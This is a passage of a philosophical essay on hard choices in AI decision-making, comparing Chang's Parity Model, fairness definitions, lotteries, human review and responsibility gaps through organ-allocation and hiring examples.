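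The researchers should also tell half of the doctors that both patients are eligible and that the software could have recommended either. Kozlovski's reasoning implies that this might make them less willing to contest the recommendation. It could just as easily make them more willing, because a doctor who knows that B is a defensible choice can choose him without first finding a mistake. She might also be more likely to ask how the software chose between them, so the researchers should record questions and objections as well as final choices.

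Finally, they should ask every doctor for her reasons. If those who saw a recommendation for A mostly cite A's age, and those who saw one for B mostly cite B's waiting time, the recommendation has shaped the reasons as well as the choice. Following a recommendation can be a sensible way to choose between eligible patients, so a large D alone would not show that the doctors had done anything wrong. It would be more worrying if they also believed their own reasons had settled the choice.

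## Handing hard choices back to people

Doctors can't defer to a recommendation that they never receive. A hospital could therefore program its software to stop whenever the reasons don't settle the choice, and hand the decision to a person. With patients A and B, this would take five steps:

1. The software detects that the reasons leave the choice open.
2. It stops without recommending either patient.
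3. It presents both patients and what favours each of them.
4. A person with the authority to decide chooses A or B.
5. The software records the decision, and whether it should affect later cases.

Ruth Chang has proposed handing hard choices back to people. Her argument depends on her view that people can do something in a hard choice that machines can't.

### Committing and drifting

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which rest on facts outside the person choosing, from will-based reasons, which that person creates by an act of will. Suppose careers in law and philosophy are on a par for a student. The pay, the hours and the work are given reasons, and together they favour neither career. She can still commit to philosophy by putting her will behind a feature of it, such as the freedom to choose her own questions. On Chang's theory, this gives her a new reason, and she now has more reason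 to become a philosopher than a lawyer.

As Goodman explains the theory, people can create will-based reasons only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can make a terrible career a good one by committing to it. Like commitments, promises give people reasons they didn't have before, but Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), point out that a promise can do this whether or not the options are on a par. You can promise to do something that you otherwise had enough reason not to do. If commitments work like promises, Chang has to explain why commitments should matter only in hard choices.

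Instead of committing, people can "drift", which means choosing an option intentionally without putting themselves behind it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a summary of a talk Chang gave in Oxford in February 2025, includes Chang's example of choosing a partner. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. If she drifts into the relationship, Harry is still only on a par with Tom and Dick. Chang calls drifting "a shame" in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in an Oxford student newspaper. Goodman is much harsher about drifting when the ethical stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt's remark that the true moral issue lay with people who went along with the Nazis without conviction.

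The interviewer suggested that even if AI can't recognise hard choices, it will make bad decisions only in those cases and do fine in the easy majority. Chang replied by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who choose your career, your city and your spouse. Each choice may be good, but you become the person your parents wanted instead of making yourself who you are. This is a strong argument against letting software run your life. It is much weaker in the organ case, because the doctor isn't shaping her own life when she chooses between patients A and B, and they have no particular interest in whether she develops as an agent.

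Chang's *Human in the Loop!* gives another argument, which doesn't depend on whose life is at stake. She says that when a machine is uncertain, can't compare its options or faces a vague concept, the relation between the options always permits a random choice. In a hard choice, she thinks, it never does, so the machine needs a person. But she allows people to drift, and someone who drifts doesn't stand behind the result either. The difference seems to be that the drifter chooses the option intentionally and a coin doesn't, but B's family might reasonably wonder why that should matter to them.

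### Chang's parity framework

Chang's design, the Parity Model, would have people decide when a machine reaches a hard choice. It would also have the machine process facts about values directly, for example that an applicant is reliable, instead of using proxies. Hiring software may treat a CV's resemblance to those of current employees as a proxy for being good at the job. As Cheng reports, Chang thinks no such proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances, and this one marks down people who merely differ from the existing staff.

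She also wants "small AI", with separate systems for separate normative problems. Hiring nurses may require a different system from hiring salespeople if different values matter in the two cases. A single system might still serve several jobs for which the same values matter.

Laitinen and Sahlgren give independent support for using values as inputs. They argue that differences in ordinary facts don't reliably match differences in value. A first car may be very useful to someone, but a tenth adds hardly anything. A machine with one missing part may be worthless as a machine. So they think designers need to include evaluative judgements in the training data even if parity doesn't exist.

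Someone still has to make those judgements, and that person may be biased. If a manager thinks of confident men as leaders and confident women as difficult, recording "leadership" instead of "resembles current staff" changes the label but keeps the bias. Chang's approach would at least make it clear which judgement to check.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build some of this using simplified "toy" models. Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead the project, which is funded by a British AI safety grant, and their team includes engineers and the logician Kit Fine. Part of the work is on recruitment software that flags a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee says which values matter most, and its answer affects both the choice and how the algorithm works afterwards. The team is also prototyping an app for personal decisions, which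 uses a language model to assess whether a choice is hard, take the user through the values at stake and ask what they might commit to.

Oxford's account describes aims and prototypes but gives no test results. In her February 2026 interview, Chang said developers still need to teach models to recognise hard choices, and that this would be expensive. So there is no evidence yet that the prototypes can tell a hard choice from an easy one.

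### Which choices people should keep

Goodman thinks AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices. He thinks it would be "unconscionable" to delegate a choice to AI when it requires people to commit to an understanding of what matters.

His main example is a choice designers face before the software handles any cases. Suppose a company wants its hiring software to be fair to two groups. Goodman cites a survey with more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions are generally incompatible. The first, calibration, requires for example that in each group, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of doing the job well really would. The other two require that good candidates have the same average score in both groups, and that bad candidates do too.

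A small calculation shows the conflict. Let 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in the other be good candidates, and let x and y be the average scores of good and bad candidates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its share of good candidates, so

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x − y = 1, which is possible only if every good candidate scores 1 and every bad candidate scores 0. Unless the software predicts perfectly, the company has to give up at least one condition.

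Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par, and that people must commit to one before a machine can apply it. The proof doesn't establish that they are on a par, because one of two incompatible definitions could still be better for hiring. But his example does show that people can answer a hard question once, when they design the system, instead of waiting for the machine to stop. If the company chooses calibration, it doesn't have to choose again for every applicant.

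Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, looks for a general test for what to delegate and bases it on the structure of the choice. When there is a right answer, we are like detectives, and a machine can help us find it. In a hard choice we are like authors deciding what to write next, so he thinks we should make the choice ourselves. He rejects the suggestion that we should keep important decisions and delegate trivial ones, because we already let machines trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars. He also denies that it matters whether a decision is personal, since it would be absurd to ignore software that could identify your ideal job just because the job was yours.

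His argument about personal decisions assumes that there is a right answer, but on his own account a hard choice doesn't have one. It then seems to matter a lot whose life it is. If software chooses your career, you lose a chance to decide the course of your own life, but if it picks one of two eligible applicants for a company, neither applicant loses that chance, because the choice was never theirs.

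The stakes matter too. Wang's choice between Lisbon and Barcelona may have the same structure as a choice between two careers, but a person who lets an app pick the city hasn't given up much. Knowing that no option is best doesn't settle whether the choice deserves anyone's time. The structure of a choice is also harder to identify than its stakes. Hospital staff know before any patient arrives that allocating organs is serious, but Goodman himself says there is no obvious way to determine in advance when a hard choice will arise. The hospital needs a way to detect hard choices if it is to use structure to decide what to delegate.

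### Detecting a hard choice

Wang sketches a detector based on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their view, a choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer A to B and also permissible to prefer B to A. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury. Wang's jurors are scoring models inside one system, each with precise but slightly different weights. Programmers often combine models by letting them vote, but Wang requires unanimity:

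- If all the models favour the same option, the system prefers it.
- If all of them score the options as equal, the system is indifferent.
- If they favour different options, the system reports a hard choice.

We can try this on the employer who can defend any weight on experience from 0.5 to 0.6. Applicant A scored 8 on experience and 4 on teamwork, and B scored 5 and 8. C was slightly worse than A on both, and E had almost no experience but scored 8.1 on teamwork.

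| Comparison | Winner at 0.5 | Winner at 0.6 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | Hard choice |
| A and B after a good reference | B | A | Hard choice |
| A and C | A | A | Prefer A |
| B and E | B | B | Prefer B |

The system passes the small improvement test, since B's good reference doesn't settle the choice. It also rejects E, which Pareto optimisation couldn't do. Two models are enough here because A's lead over B, 7w − 4, is linear in w, so an applicant who leads at both ends of the range leads everywhere in between.

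The method also doesn't require anyone to label pairs of applicants, which addresses a worry of Laitinen and Sahlgren's. Since parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, they expect that a machine would have to learn it from data about pairs, which would make the dataset hugely complex. A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs. In the table, A forms a hard choice with each version of B, even though one version is better than the other. The system computed this from each applicant's own scores and a range of weights.

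However, which choices count as hard depends on the range of weights. With 0.6 as the upper limit, the choice between A and B stops being hard when B's teamwork score passes 8.5. An employer who can't justify a weight of exactly 0.57 will probably find it just as difficult to justify a limit of exactly 0.6. Using a range therefore still involves false precision at its limits, though this affects fewer cases.

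Changing only the weights may also be too narrow a test. Applicant D, who scored 6 on both criteria, ranks below B at every weight from 0.5 to 0.6, so the system would never show her to the employer. But an employer could reasonably want an all-rounder. If one model in the jury scored applicants by their weaker criterion, D would get 6, B would get 5 and A would get 4. The models would then rank D and B differently, and D would be on the shortlist. So the jury needs to include every defensible way of combining the criteria, and a designer could easily miss one.

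The models must also agree on the facts. If one hospital model predicts that A will live ten years with the organ and another predicts four, the hospital has a reason to examine A again, but the disagreement doesn't show that the choice is hard. Wang similarly distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, which considers a range of weights because the correct ones are unknown, whereas a hard choice has no correct weights. A hospital could separate the two problems by giving every juror the same medical predictions and varying only how the jurors combine them.

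Wang doesn't claim to have tested whether the idea is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score. A language model can readily label a choice as hard, which might make it seem like a cheaper detector, but it may still pick an option instead of stopping. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* also asked models to identify the correct solution to a matching problem, sometimes with "none of the above" among the answers. The models used that answer unreliably, and when no correct solution was present, they tended to pick one that met a weaker version of the requirement. Those problems had definite answers, so this is only indirect evidence about hard choices.

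### The cost of stopping

Even a perfect detector of hard choices wouldn't help a system that can't wait for a person to answer. Suppose a self-driving car selects a trajectory ten times a second, and one selection in a thousand is a hard choice. The car would ask its passenger to decide 36 times an hour, usually with far too little time to answer. Wang thinks the same problem probably arises in automated trading and in medical and military uses of AI. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine a delivery robot that phones its user when it faces a hard choice. They accept that this would work, but it would limit the use of fully autonomous robots.

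Human review is more practical where decisions are slow and infrequent. Even there, the time it takes depends on how common hard choices are, which nobody has measured. If an agency decides 200 cases a day and 20% of them are hard, reviewing those 40 cases for fifteen minutes each takes ten hours of staff time a day. Reviewers with less time will presumably start to pick quickly, which means they will drift even though the agency has paid for software to detect hard choices. Chang recommends her model for law, health, business and politics because she thinks hard choices are so common there, but that also means the software would stop most often in those fields.

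But software that leaves the final choice to people can still save them work. If 300 people apply for a job and the software correctly reduces them to four whom it can't rank, the committee reads four files instead of 300. The hospital also still benefits from software that excludes patients whose bodies would reject the organ. The software helps much less when people wanted it so that they wouldn't have to be involved, as with the car.

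Because reviewers readily follow recommendations, the software should present the remaining options without rankings or total scores and should vary the order of the files. It could show the doctor that A would probably live longer with the organ, that B has waited longer, and that the hospital's standards don't determine which matters more here. She could still ask for more tests, since the detector may be wrong.

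### Whether a machine could resolve the choice itself

If people can't always step in, perhaps the machine could do what Chang thinks people do. Wang calls the obstacle to this the Resolution Problem. An agent resolves a hard choice, in this sense, when it forms a preference where it had none, through deliberation in which the agent changes. Flipping a coin or switching off all but one of the jurors doesn't count. Sartre's student would have resolved his choice if he had thought about his mother and the war until he became someone who put the war first.

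Wang says that no known technology lets AI systems change their objectives in the way people reconsider their ends. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. It isn't obvious why this sets them apart from people, since upbringing also shapes how people deliberate. Wang answers that when people revise their ends, they usually aren't serving a higher authority's purposes. This is a difference in independence, so it may be a matter of degree.

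Laitinen and Sahlgren's objection would apply even to a very independent machine. They argue that robots lack "normative powers", the ability to create reasons or duties as people do when they promise or sign a contract. Similarly, only the chairperson can run a meeting, even if someone else in the room would do it well. A robot may select A, but it has no will or personal authority that others should respect, so its selection gives nobody a new reason to favour A. This seems right about today's machines, but it relies on a view about who has authority and wouldn't persuade someone who thought sophisticated deliberation was enough to confer it.

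Wang is undecided about whether we should want machines that can resolve hard choices. A machine that could revise its objectives might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours, and its decisions would become harder to interpret. But Wang also suggests that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because its internal states no longer cause the choice. Machines would therefore have to resolve hard choices if we ever wanted to hold them accountable for those choices, which Wang admits is a big "if". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's remark about the coin also counts against this argument, because someone who knowingly relies on a coin remains accountable for doing so.

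A machine that resolved hard choices would weaken meaningful human control because it would make the tracing condition harder to meet. If the software chose A because it had revised its own criteria for what matters, the hospital's staff might be unable to explain or endorse that revision.

### Committing on someone else's behalf

A person handed a hard choice is often deciding about somebody else. Chang's examples of commitment are mostly about people's own lives, and a student who commits to philosophy clearly has the right to do so. A doctor who puts her will behind the value of youth has, at most, created a reason for herself, and B can object that she had no right to make his chances of survival depend on it. We might admire someone for standing by Harry, but an official who stood by one of two applicants in the same way would be showing favouritism.

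She might instead commit on behalf of the hospital. Kozlovski thinks that groups face such questions too, and asks whether a company is committed to teamwork or efficiency, and whether a society puts the worst off first. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare commitment to a meeting that makes a binding decision. But a four-to-three vote binds the three who opposed it, and they may not have put their wills behind anything. The meeting's authority makes the decision binding, and an official needs the same kind of authority, whether or not she feels personally committed.

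Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adapt Chang's idea to settings with many stakeholders. They define commitment as a developer's pledge to stakeholders about how a system is intended to operate. Patients could hold a developer to such a pledge, which they can't do with a doctor's private resolve. But Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers are entitled to make hard choices for users in advance. They point out that the designer of a faulty voting machine has power over an election but no right to decide it. Developers may therefore still need someone else to authorise what they pledge to do.

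One benefit of returning the choice to the doctor is that she can explain it to B's family. If she chose A because A would live longer with the organ, she can tell them that this reason settled the choice and that she made it, which she couldn't do when she merely signed the software's recommendation. The family can then ask who authorised her to decide on that basis.

### Treating like cases alike

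In Chang's design, a commitment also changes how the algorithm treats later cases, so the software must record more than which candidate won. It should give experience more weight next time if the hiring committee committed to experience, but not if the committee drifted into choosing A, because drifting doesn't change the committee's values. Chang argues that people must actually make the commitment. Even if a machine could predict what they would commit to, acting on the prediction would make its values diverge from theirs. A form could ask the committee whether it committed or drifted, but a busy committee might tick "committed" just to finish the form.

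Suppose the commitment is real, and the committee narrows its range of weights from 0.5–0.6 to 0.58–0.6. A now beats B at every permitted weight, so the software can choose between similar applicants without asking. But after B's good reference, B leads by about 6.37 to 6.32 at 0.58 and A leads by 6.4 to 6.3 at 0.6, so that choice is still hard. Laitinen and Sahlgren predicted that a commitment to prefer one option to another would settle that comparison, but that a slightly better version of the losing option could make the choice hard again. People would have to keep answering new questions, though perhaps less often.

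The commitment also means that the committee treats people differently when perhaps it should treat them alike. An applicant like B had a chance of getting the job last month, but someone with the same scores who applies next month will have none against an applicant like A. If a different pair had come up first, the committee might have committed to teamwork instead, which would have favored applicants like B. The order in which files arrive would then affect everyone who applies later, and it is no better a reason for the committee's decisions than it was for the software's.

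Such differences are harmless when individuals choose for themselves. Two students with identical talents and prospects can choose different careers, and neither has a complaint. But patients with identical claims do have a complaint if their treatment depends on the hospital. If one hospital commits to prioritizing waiting time and another to prioritizing expected benefit, B may get an organ at the first and die at the second. Letting each doctor decide case by case would make this worse, because B's chances would then depend on who was on duty.

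The hospitals could agree on one commitment before they know which patients it will favour. Every hospital would then treat B the same way, but the commitment would be a rule that the software could apply without calling a doctor.

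## Settling the choice by rule, by lot or by other forms of control

Such a rule doesn't have to come from an act of will. The hospitals may have a vague standard, such as medical benefit. They could choose one of several legitimate precise versions of it, publish that version and apply it to every patient. Making a vague standard precise enough to decide cases with it is called precisification. Whoever adopts the rule decides between patients like A and B in advance, so nobody has to decide when a liver arrives.

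### Sharpening a standard

The employer who can defend any weight on experience from 0.5 to 0.6 might adopt 0.55 for everyone. Whoever ranks first at 0.55 can't be worse than a rival at every defensible weight, so the software still satisfies the weak reading of tracking, as long as the employer has the other criteria right.

A fixed weight also avoids the trouble that Broome found with Sartre's student, who made a dangerous journey after passing up a safe one. The student could defend each decision, but only by using a different standard for each. Someone who keeps to one precise standard never ends up with an option that is definitely worse than one she passed up. But a fixed weight makes the same kind of applicant lose every time.

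An employer could instead use a coarser standard. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges*, imagine a company that wants to hire an ethicist. The candidates are Alex and Bill, who are philosophers, and Connie, a computer scientist with industry experience. The software puts Alex slightly ahead of Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. That one paper seems unlikely to settle how either philosopher compares with Connie.

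Sahlgren and Laitinen consider Hsieh's suggestion that some values are "clumpy", like the grades a teacher gives to essays. The company decides how finely to sort the applicants, for example into "top-notch" and "unsuitable", and everyone in the same group then counts as exactly equal. If Alex scores 0.9 and Bill 0.89 but both are top-notch, neither is the better choice. This turns a hard choice into a tie, which the company can break however it likes. But if the boundary happens to fall at 0.895, Alex gets an interview and Bill doesn't. Coarse sorting also implies that a small improvement makes no difference between two philosophers, which is harder to accept than the same claim about Alex and Connie.

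Finnish law has a public rule for choices like these. When applicants have "roughly the same qualifications", an employer may choose one from an underrepresented group. Sahlgren and Laitinen think a decision counts as positive action of this kind only if the employer assesses everyone by the same criteria, the chosen applicant is good enough in her own right, and she is roughly equal to her rival.

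They argue that common technical methods for correcting bias don't do this. Separate models or pass marks for each group break the requirement of identical criteria. Another method accepts members of the underrepresented group who fall just short of the pass mark. It can keep a single standard, but it doesn't determine which of two applicants gets a job when they compete for it. The software would need an explicit instruction to choose the underrepresented applicant whenever the two are close enough, and someone would have to decide how close that is.

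The Finnish rule is similar in form to the rule in the software that recommends a man whenever one is eligible. Both use group membership to choose between acceptable candidates. The Finnish rule is easier to defend because it is meant to reduce a disadvantage, while the software's rule adds to one.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

Goodman thinks fairness is an "essentially contested concept", a term he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. People who disagree about such a concept all have respectable arguments, and no further argument will settle the dispute. Some answers are still clearly wrong, such as giving every job to a man, but he thinks people have to commit to one of the remaining answers.

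The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved disappears if the software predicts perfectly. Other definitions can conflict even then. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the company has 100 interviews to offer. Of the men, 60 are good candidates, and of the women, 40 are. "Demographic parity" requires the company to interview the same share of each group. "Equal opportunity" requires it to interview the same share of the good candidates in each group. With perfect predictions, the company would probably do this:

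| Definition | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Good men interviewed | Good women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| Equal opportunity | 60 | 40 | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |

The choice of definition changes the result for ten men and ten women. The company could roughly satisfy both, but only by making mistakes on purpose. It would have to turn away about seven good female candidates and give the remaining interview places to about 17 weaker ones.

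One reason to choose equal opportunity here is that nobody gets an interview ahead of a better candidate. But the case for demographic parity is stronger if fewer women count as good candidates because employers have denied them the relevant experience. The reasons might therefore favour different definitions in different companies, which makes it harder to believe that the two definitions are on a par.

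Sahlgren and Laitinen raise a similar objection. If choosing a definition is purely a hard choice, no principle of fairness can favour one answer, and we can only commit to one or use a fair procedure. Yet a society might vote for the definition that most benefits the worst off, and someone could reasonably argue that fairness required that definition all along. They compare the definitions to applicants for the job of best conception of fairness. People can test the definitions, compare their strengths and build new ones. They also point out that some conflicts between definitions depend on present circumstances. In the example, if half of each group were good candidates, both definitions would give 50 interviews to men and 50 to women.

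This doesn't refute Goodman, because a long investigation could still leave two definitions that nobody can rank. It does mean that an institution should give its arguments for the definition it adopts and be prepared to change that definition. Goodman suspects that research on algorithmic fairness has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit to a definition without legislation. If he is right, legislators may have to choose one, and they would then be accountable for the choice.

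### Deliberating over the rule

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz propose a framework for making such choices with the people they affect. It divides the development of a system into four practices, each with its own dilemma.

| Practice | What people must decide | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the system is for and whom it serves | Including enough people, or reaching a workable decision |
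| Featurisation | What the model can represent | Leaving out something important, or representing it badly |
| Optimisation | What counts as good performance | Meeting the written specification, or working safely in practice |
| Integration | How people oversee the system in use | Letting people leave, or giving them a say |

Developers return to the decisions in the table as problems appear. For example, a hospital might consult patients about its waiting-time rule and later discover that the records don't show when people first became ill. It would then have to reconsider what the software measures, and perhaps the rule itself.

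The framework relies heavily on dissent. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Dobbe and colleagues treat an objection as evidence that a specification may need changing, and they want developers to give people a way to object at every stage. If people still can't agree on what a system should measure, not building it should remain an option.

An earlier version of the paper describes a dispute over the confidence threshold in Amazon's face recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a sensitive task.

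A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones, so someone has to decide how many of each are acceptable. Amazon recommended a threshold but left the choice to its customers. A police force that never changes the default setting therefore uses a threshold that nobody may have chosen for police work. The people in the photographs had no part in Amazon's agreements with its customers. Dobbe and colleagues interpret the dispute as a disagreement about whether such private agreements or public assurances should define protection from harm.

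The framework helps people notice such decisions, but it doesn't tell them what to decide. Dobbe and colleagues call it a conceptual depiction and report no trial of it. Applying Chang's idea to many stakeholders also makes it easy to mistake disagreement for underdetermination, since patients and doctors might disagree because one group has a bad argument. Someone who needs a liver can hardly leave, so a hospital has to rely almost entirely on giving patients a say.

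### Whether responsibility for a rule reaches each result

An official who adopts the waiting-time rule knows that some patients with strong claims will die because others have waited longer, though she doesn't know which patients. She can also understand why their families might confront her about it. This foresight and understanding are most of what the tracing condition requires. If B dies because A had waited longer, responsibility for how the hospital chose between them can be traced to her, even though she may have done nothing wrong.

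Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case in which a captain tells Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who designed the choice. Likewise, a doctor who has to apply the official's rule didn't design the choice between A and B. The official decided what would count when two patients need the same liver, though she is unlike the captain in other respects, since she didn't create the shortage.

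She isn't responsible for every result in the same way. Suppose B's clinic lost his referral, and he joined the waiting list six months late. The rule favours A, but the idea behind it, that people should be served in turn, favours B. The official can hardly have endorsed that result, though she may still have to explain why nobody could correct B's date. If instead the software misreads the date, whoever built or tested it may be responsible.

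A rule that nobody can interpret causes a different problem. Most people can predict who will benefit from a waiting-time rule, but hardly anyone could predict who would benefit from a weight of 0.55 rather than 0.57. An official who chose 0.55 without examining its effects would understand very little of what she was answering for. She could learn much more by applying both weights to past cases before adopting either.

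Committees make tracing harder because each member can say that the rule would have passed without their vote. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help with responsibility gaps in warfare, and it might also help in hospitals. But tracing still has to lead to at least one person, so a committee needs a member who could explain the rule to B's family and who accepts that the family may ask for an explanation.

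### Picking between equals

Rules can also fail to settle a choice, for instance when two patients joined the list on the same day. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, which people do for a reason, from picking, which they do when they are indifferent between the options but want one of them. A shopper in front of identical tins of soup has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take one rather than another, so she picks.

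Tossing a coin is a way to pick without being swayed by habit or prejudice. It suits a tie because the shopper has already compared the tins and found them equal. In a hard choice, nobody has found the options equal, and Chang rejects random choice there. But if either option is rationally permissible, as Raz thought, it isn't obvious why selecting one by lot would be impermissible.

Treating hard choices as ties has a practical danger, however. Suppose a third patient, C, has a slightly weaker claim than A by every standard, but the choice between B and C is as hard as the choice between A and B. The hospital compares the patients in pairs, starting with A and B, and tosses a coin whenever it can't rank them. Half the time B wins, and the hospital then tosses again between B and C. So C gets the organ a quarter of the time, although A had a better claim.

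The hospital can avoid this by first removing every patient whom another definitely beats, then holding a single draw. That leaves A and B, each with an even chance. The order wouldn't matter with true ties, because if A and B were exactly equal, C would be worse than both.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that fairness often requires randomness. When software ranks people and gives the places to those at the top, everyone below the line gets nothing, however good their claims. A lottery can take account of those claims by giving each person some chance of a place.

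One version is a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better odds. If there is one place and person i has a claim of strength cᵢ, then

P(i gets the place) = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

A lottery weighted by strength of claim gives claims of strength 3 and 2 chances of 60% and 40%. This works only if the strengths have a common unit, and in a hard choice they don't. An employer who can't justify a weight of 0.55 when choosing between applicants probably can't justify a 55% chance either. Giving everyone eligible an equal chance avoids the problem, since a hospital, for example, needs only a list of their names.

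Critics of lotteries usually object that the organ may go to someone who benefits less. This is a serious objection to including patients with clearly weaker claims, but it has little force between A and B, because neither has the better claim. It is also weaker when the ranking is unreliable. If software predicts that one patient will live 9.1 years with the organ and another 9.0, with a margin of error of two years, a draw between them loses very little expected benefit.

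A lottery has drawbacks that a rule doesn't. Patients can't predict when their turn will come, and a dishonest official can repeat the draw until a favourite wins, so somebody outside the hospital needs to be able to check the draw. But a lottery doesn't exclude the same kind of person every time, as a fixed rule can.

An institution can combine the methods. It might use medical criteria to exclude ineligible patients, waiting time to choose among the rest, and a draw only when two have waited about equally long. It would still have to decide how small a difference in waiting time calls for a draw.

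### Who answers for the coin

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that someone who knowingly relies on a coin "cannot blame the system" for the result. She is accountable for deciding to use a coin, for the options she tossed it to settle, and for the chance each option had. If one option was to give the organ to a patient whose body would reject it, she can't excuse the result by pointing to the coin toss. If both patients were eligible and the toss wasn't rigged, she can defend the result by defending the method. Nobody can explain why the winner deserved to win the toss, but she doesn't need to, because nobody claimed that he did.

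The same applies to software only if its users know how it chooses. If a doctor believes the software picked the better candidate when it actually went by the order of the files, the doctor hasn't knowingly relied on an arbitrary method. The software's designer may have, or perhaps nobody has. An open lottery can therefore leave people with more control than a precise score, even though the lottery responds to fewer reasons.

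### Control that doesn't depend on reasons

Another response to the problem Kozlovski raises is to stop defining control by reasons, at least where reasons don't settle the outcome. Davidovic, in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), suggests first asking what the control is for, and Linda Eggert has asked a similar question about weapons. People may want control for safety, responsibility, dignity or democratic consent, and these purposes can require different arrangements.

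In the organ case, safety mainly requires that the software never recommend a patient whom the transplant would harm. Democratic consent requires that the public have a say in the rule. Neither requires that the reasons favour A over B. Dignity is harder to satisfy, because B might object to having a machine decide whether he lives even if its rule was fair and public.

Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over systems that don't track their moral reasons. His example is a thermostat that learns to keep his office at whatever temperature feels right to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a colleague with a medical condition is coming and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat has no access to that reason. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat but has failed in his duty to his colleague.

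Defenders of tracking can reply that their "system" includes Wood as well as the thermostat, and that he could have responded to the reason. But Wood adds that his point holds even if he can change the setting only in the morning, so that neither he nor the thermostat can respond to a visitor who arrives at noon. The two sides then disagree about what "control" means. For Wood it is enough that he set the system's limits and can answer for them, whereas tracking requires some part of the system to respond when the reasons change.

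Wood's main concern is weapons that select and attack targets after people have lost the ability to intervene. An anti-tank weapon might distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. These limits make the weapon much less likely to encounter farm machinery, even though they don't improve its ability to recognise it. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks control over the policy loop is what matters.

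This assumes that users know the weapon's limitations and act in good faith, and Wood excludes systems that keep learning while in use. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* is stricter and concludes that weapons with no human supervision should be prohibited. The example of a farmer who goes out at night because his cow is calving shows why someone might want supervision. The farmer gives the commander a strong reason to stop, but the weapon cannot respond to that reason.

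Hospitals can also limit which records train the software, which facts about a patient it receives and which recommendations it may make. If it never receives a patient's sex, it can't use that fact directly, though other records may reveal it. These limits rule out some results, but they don't determine which patient the software should choose when several remain possible.

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. This distinction is difficult to apply to hard choices. If the hospital wants the organ to go to an eligible patient, the software extends the hospital's will by recommending one. But if nobody at the hospital has any view on whether A or B should get it, the software's choice between them doesn't extend anyone's will. Wood's kind of control makes this less alarming, because the hospital has limited what the software can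 do, but it doesn't provide a reason for choosing A.

### Leaving tragic choices to machines

It may sometimes be good that nobody chose A. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should welcome some responsibility gaps. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. People cope by pretending that the choice wasn't tragic, by delegating it to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the psychological consequences. Each approach has drawbacks, and delegation normally moves the burden to another person. Danaher thinks that a machine can take over the choice without suffering from it, but that we get this benefit only if we accept the resulting responsibility gap.

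Not all tragic choices are hard choices in the sense used here, because a person can have good reason to regret even the best option. The organ case is both tragic and hard. A doctor who must choose between dying patients every month may well burn out, and sparing her this is a benefit.

However, the coin example suggests that the gap would be smaller than Danaher's argument requires. A hospital that knowingly gives the choice to a machine is accountable for doing so, and for which patients the machine may consider. Danaher could answer that the machine still spares the doctor the burden of having chosen A over B herself. That seems right, but a public rule or a lottery would do the same, and would still let the hospital tell B's family exactly how it made the choice.

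Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring offer a different argument in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023). They think it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, whether or not they feel burdened by it, so there is some reason to let machines decide where wrongdoing is likely. This argument doesn't help much with A and B, because a doctor who chooses fairly between two eligible patients does nothing wrong. It applies better to decisions in which people often act wrongly, but those are the ones after which victims may most want someone to hold responsible.

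Organisations could also abuse Danaher's argument. A company that rejects an applicant, or a hospital that has neglected its equipment, would have an incentive to describe an ordinary bad decision as a tragic one and blame the software. To rely on the argument honestly, a hospital would have to identify the tragic choices beforehand and say publicly that it was leaving them to a machine. But then someone at the hospital would have to answer for that policy.
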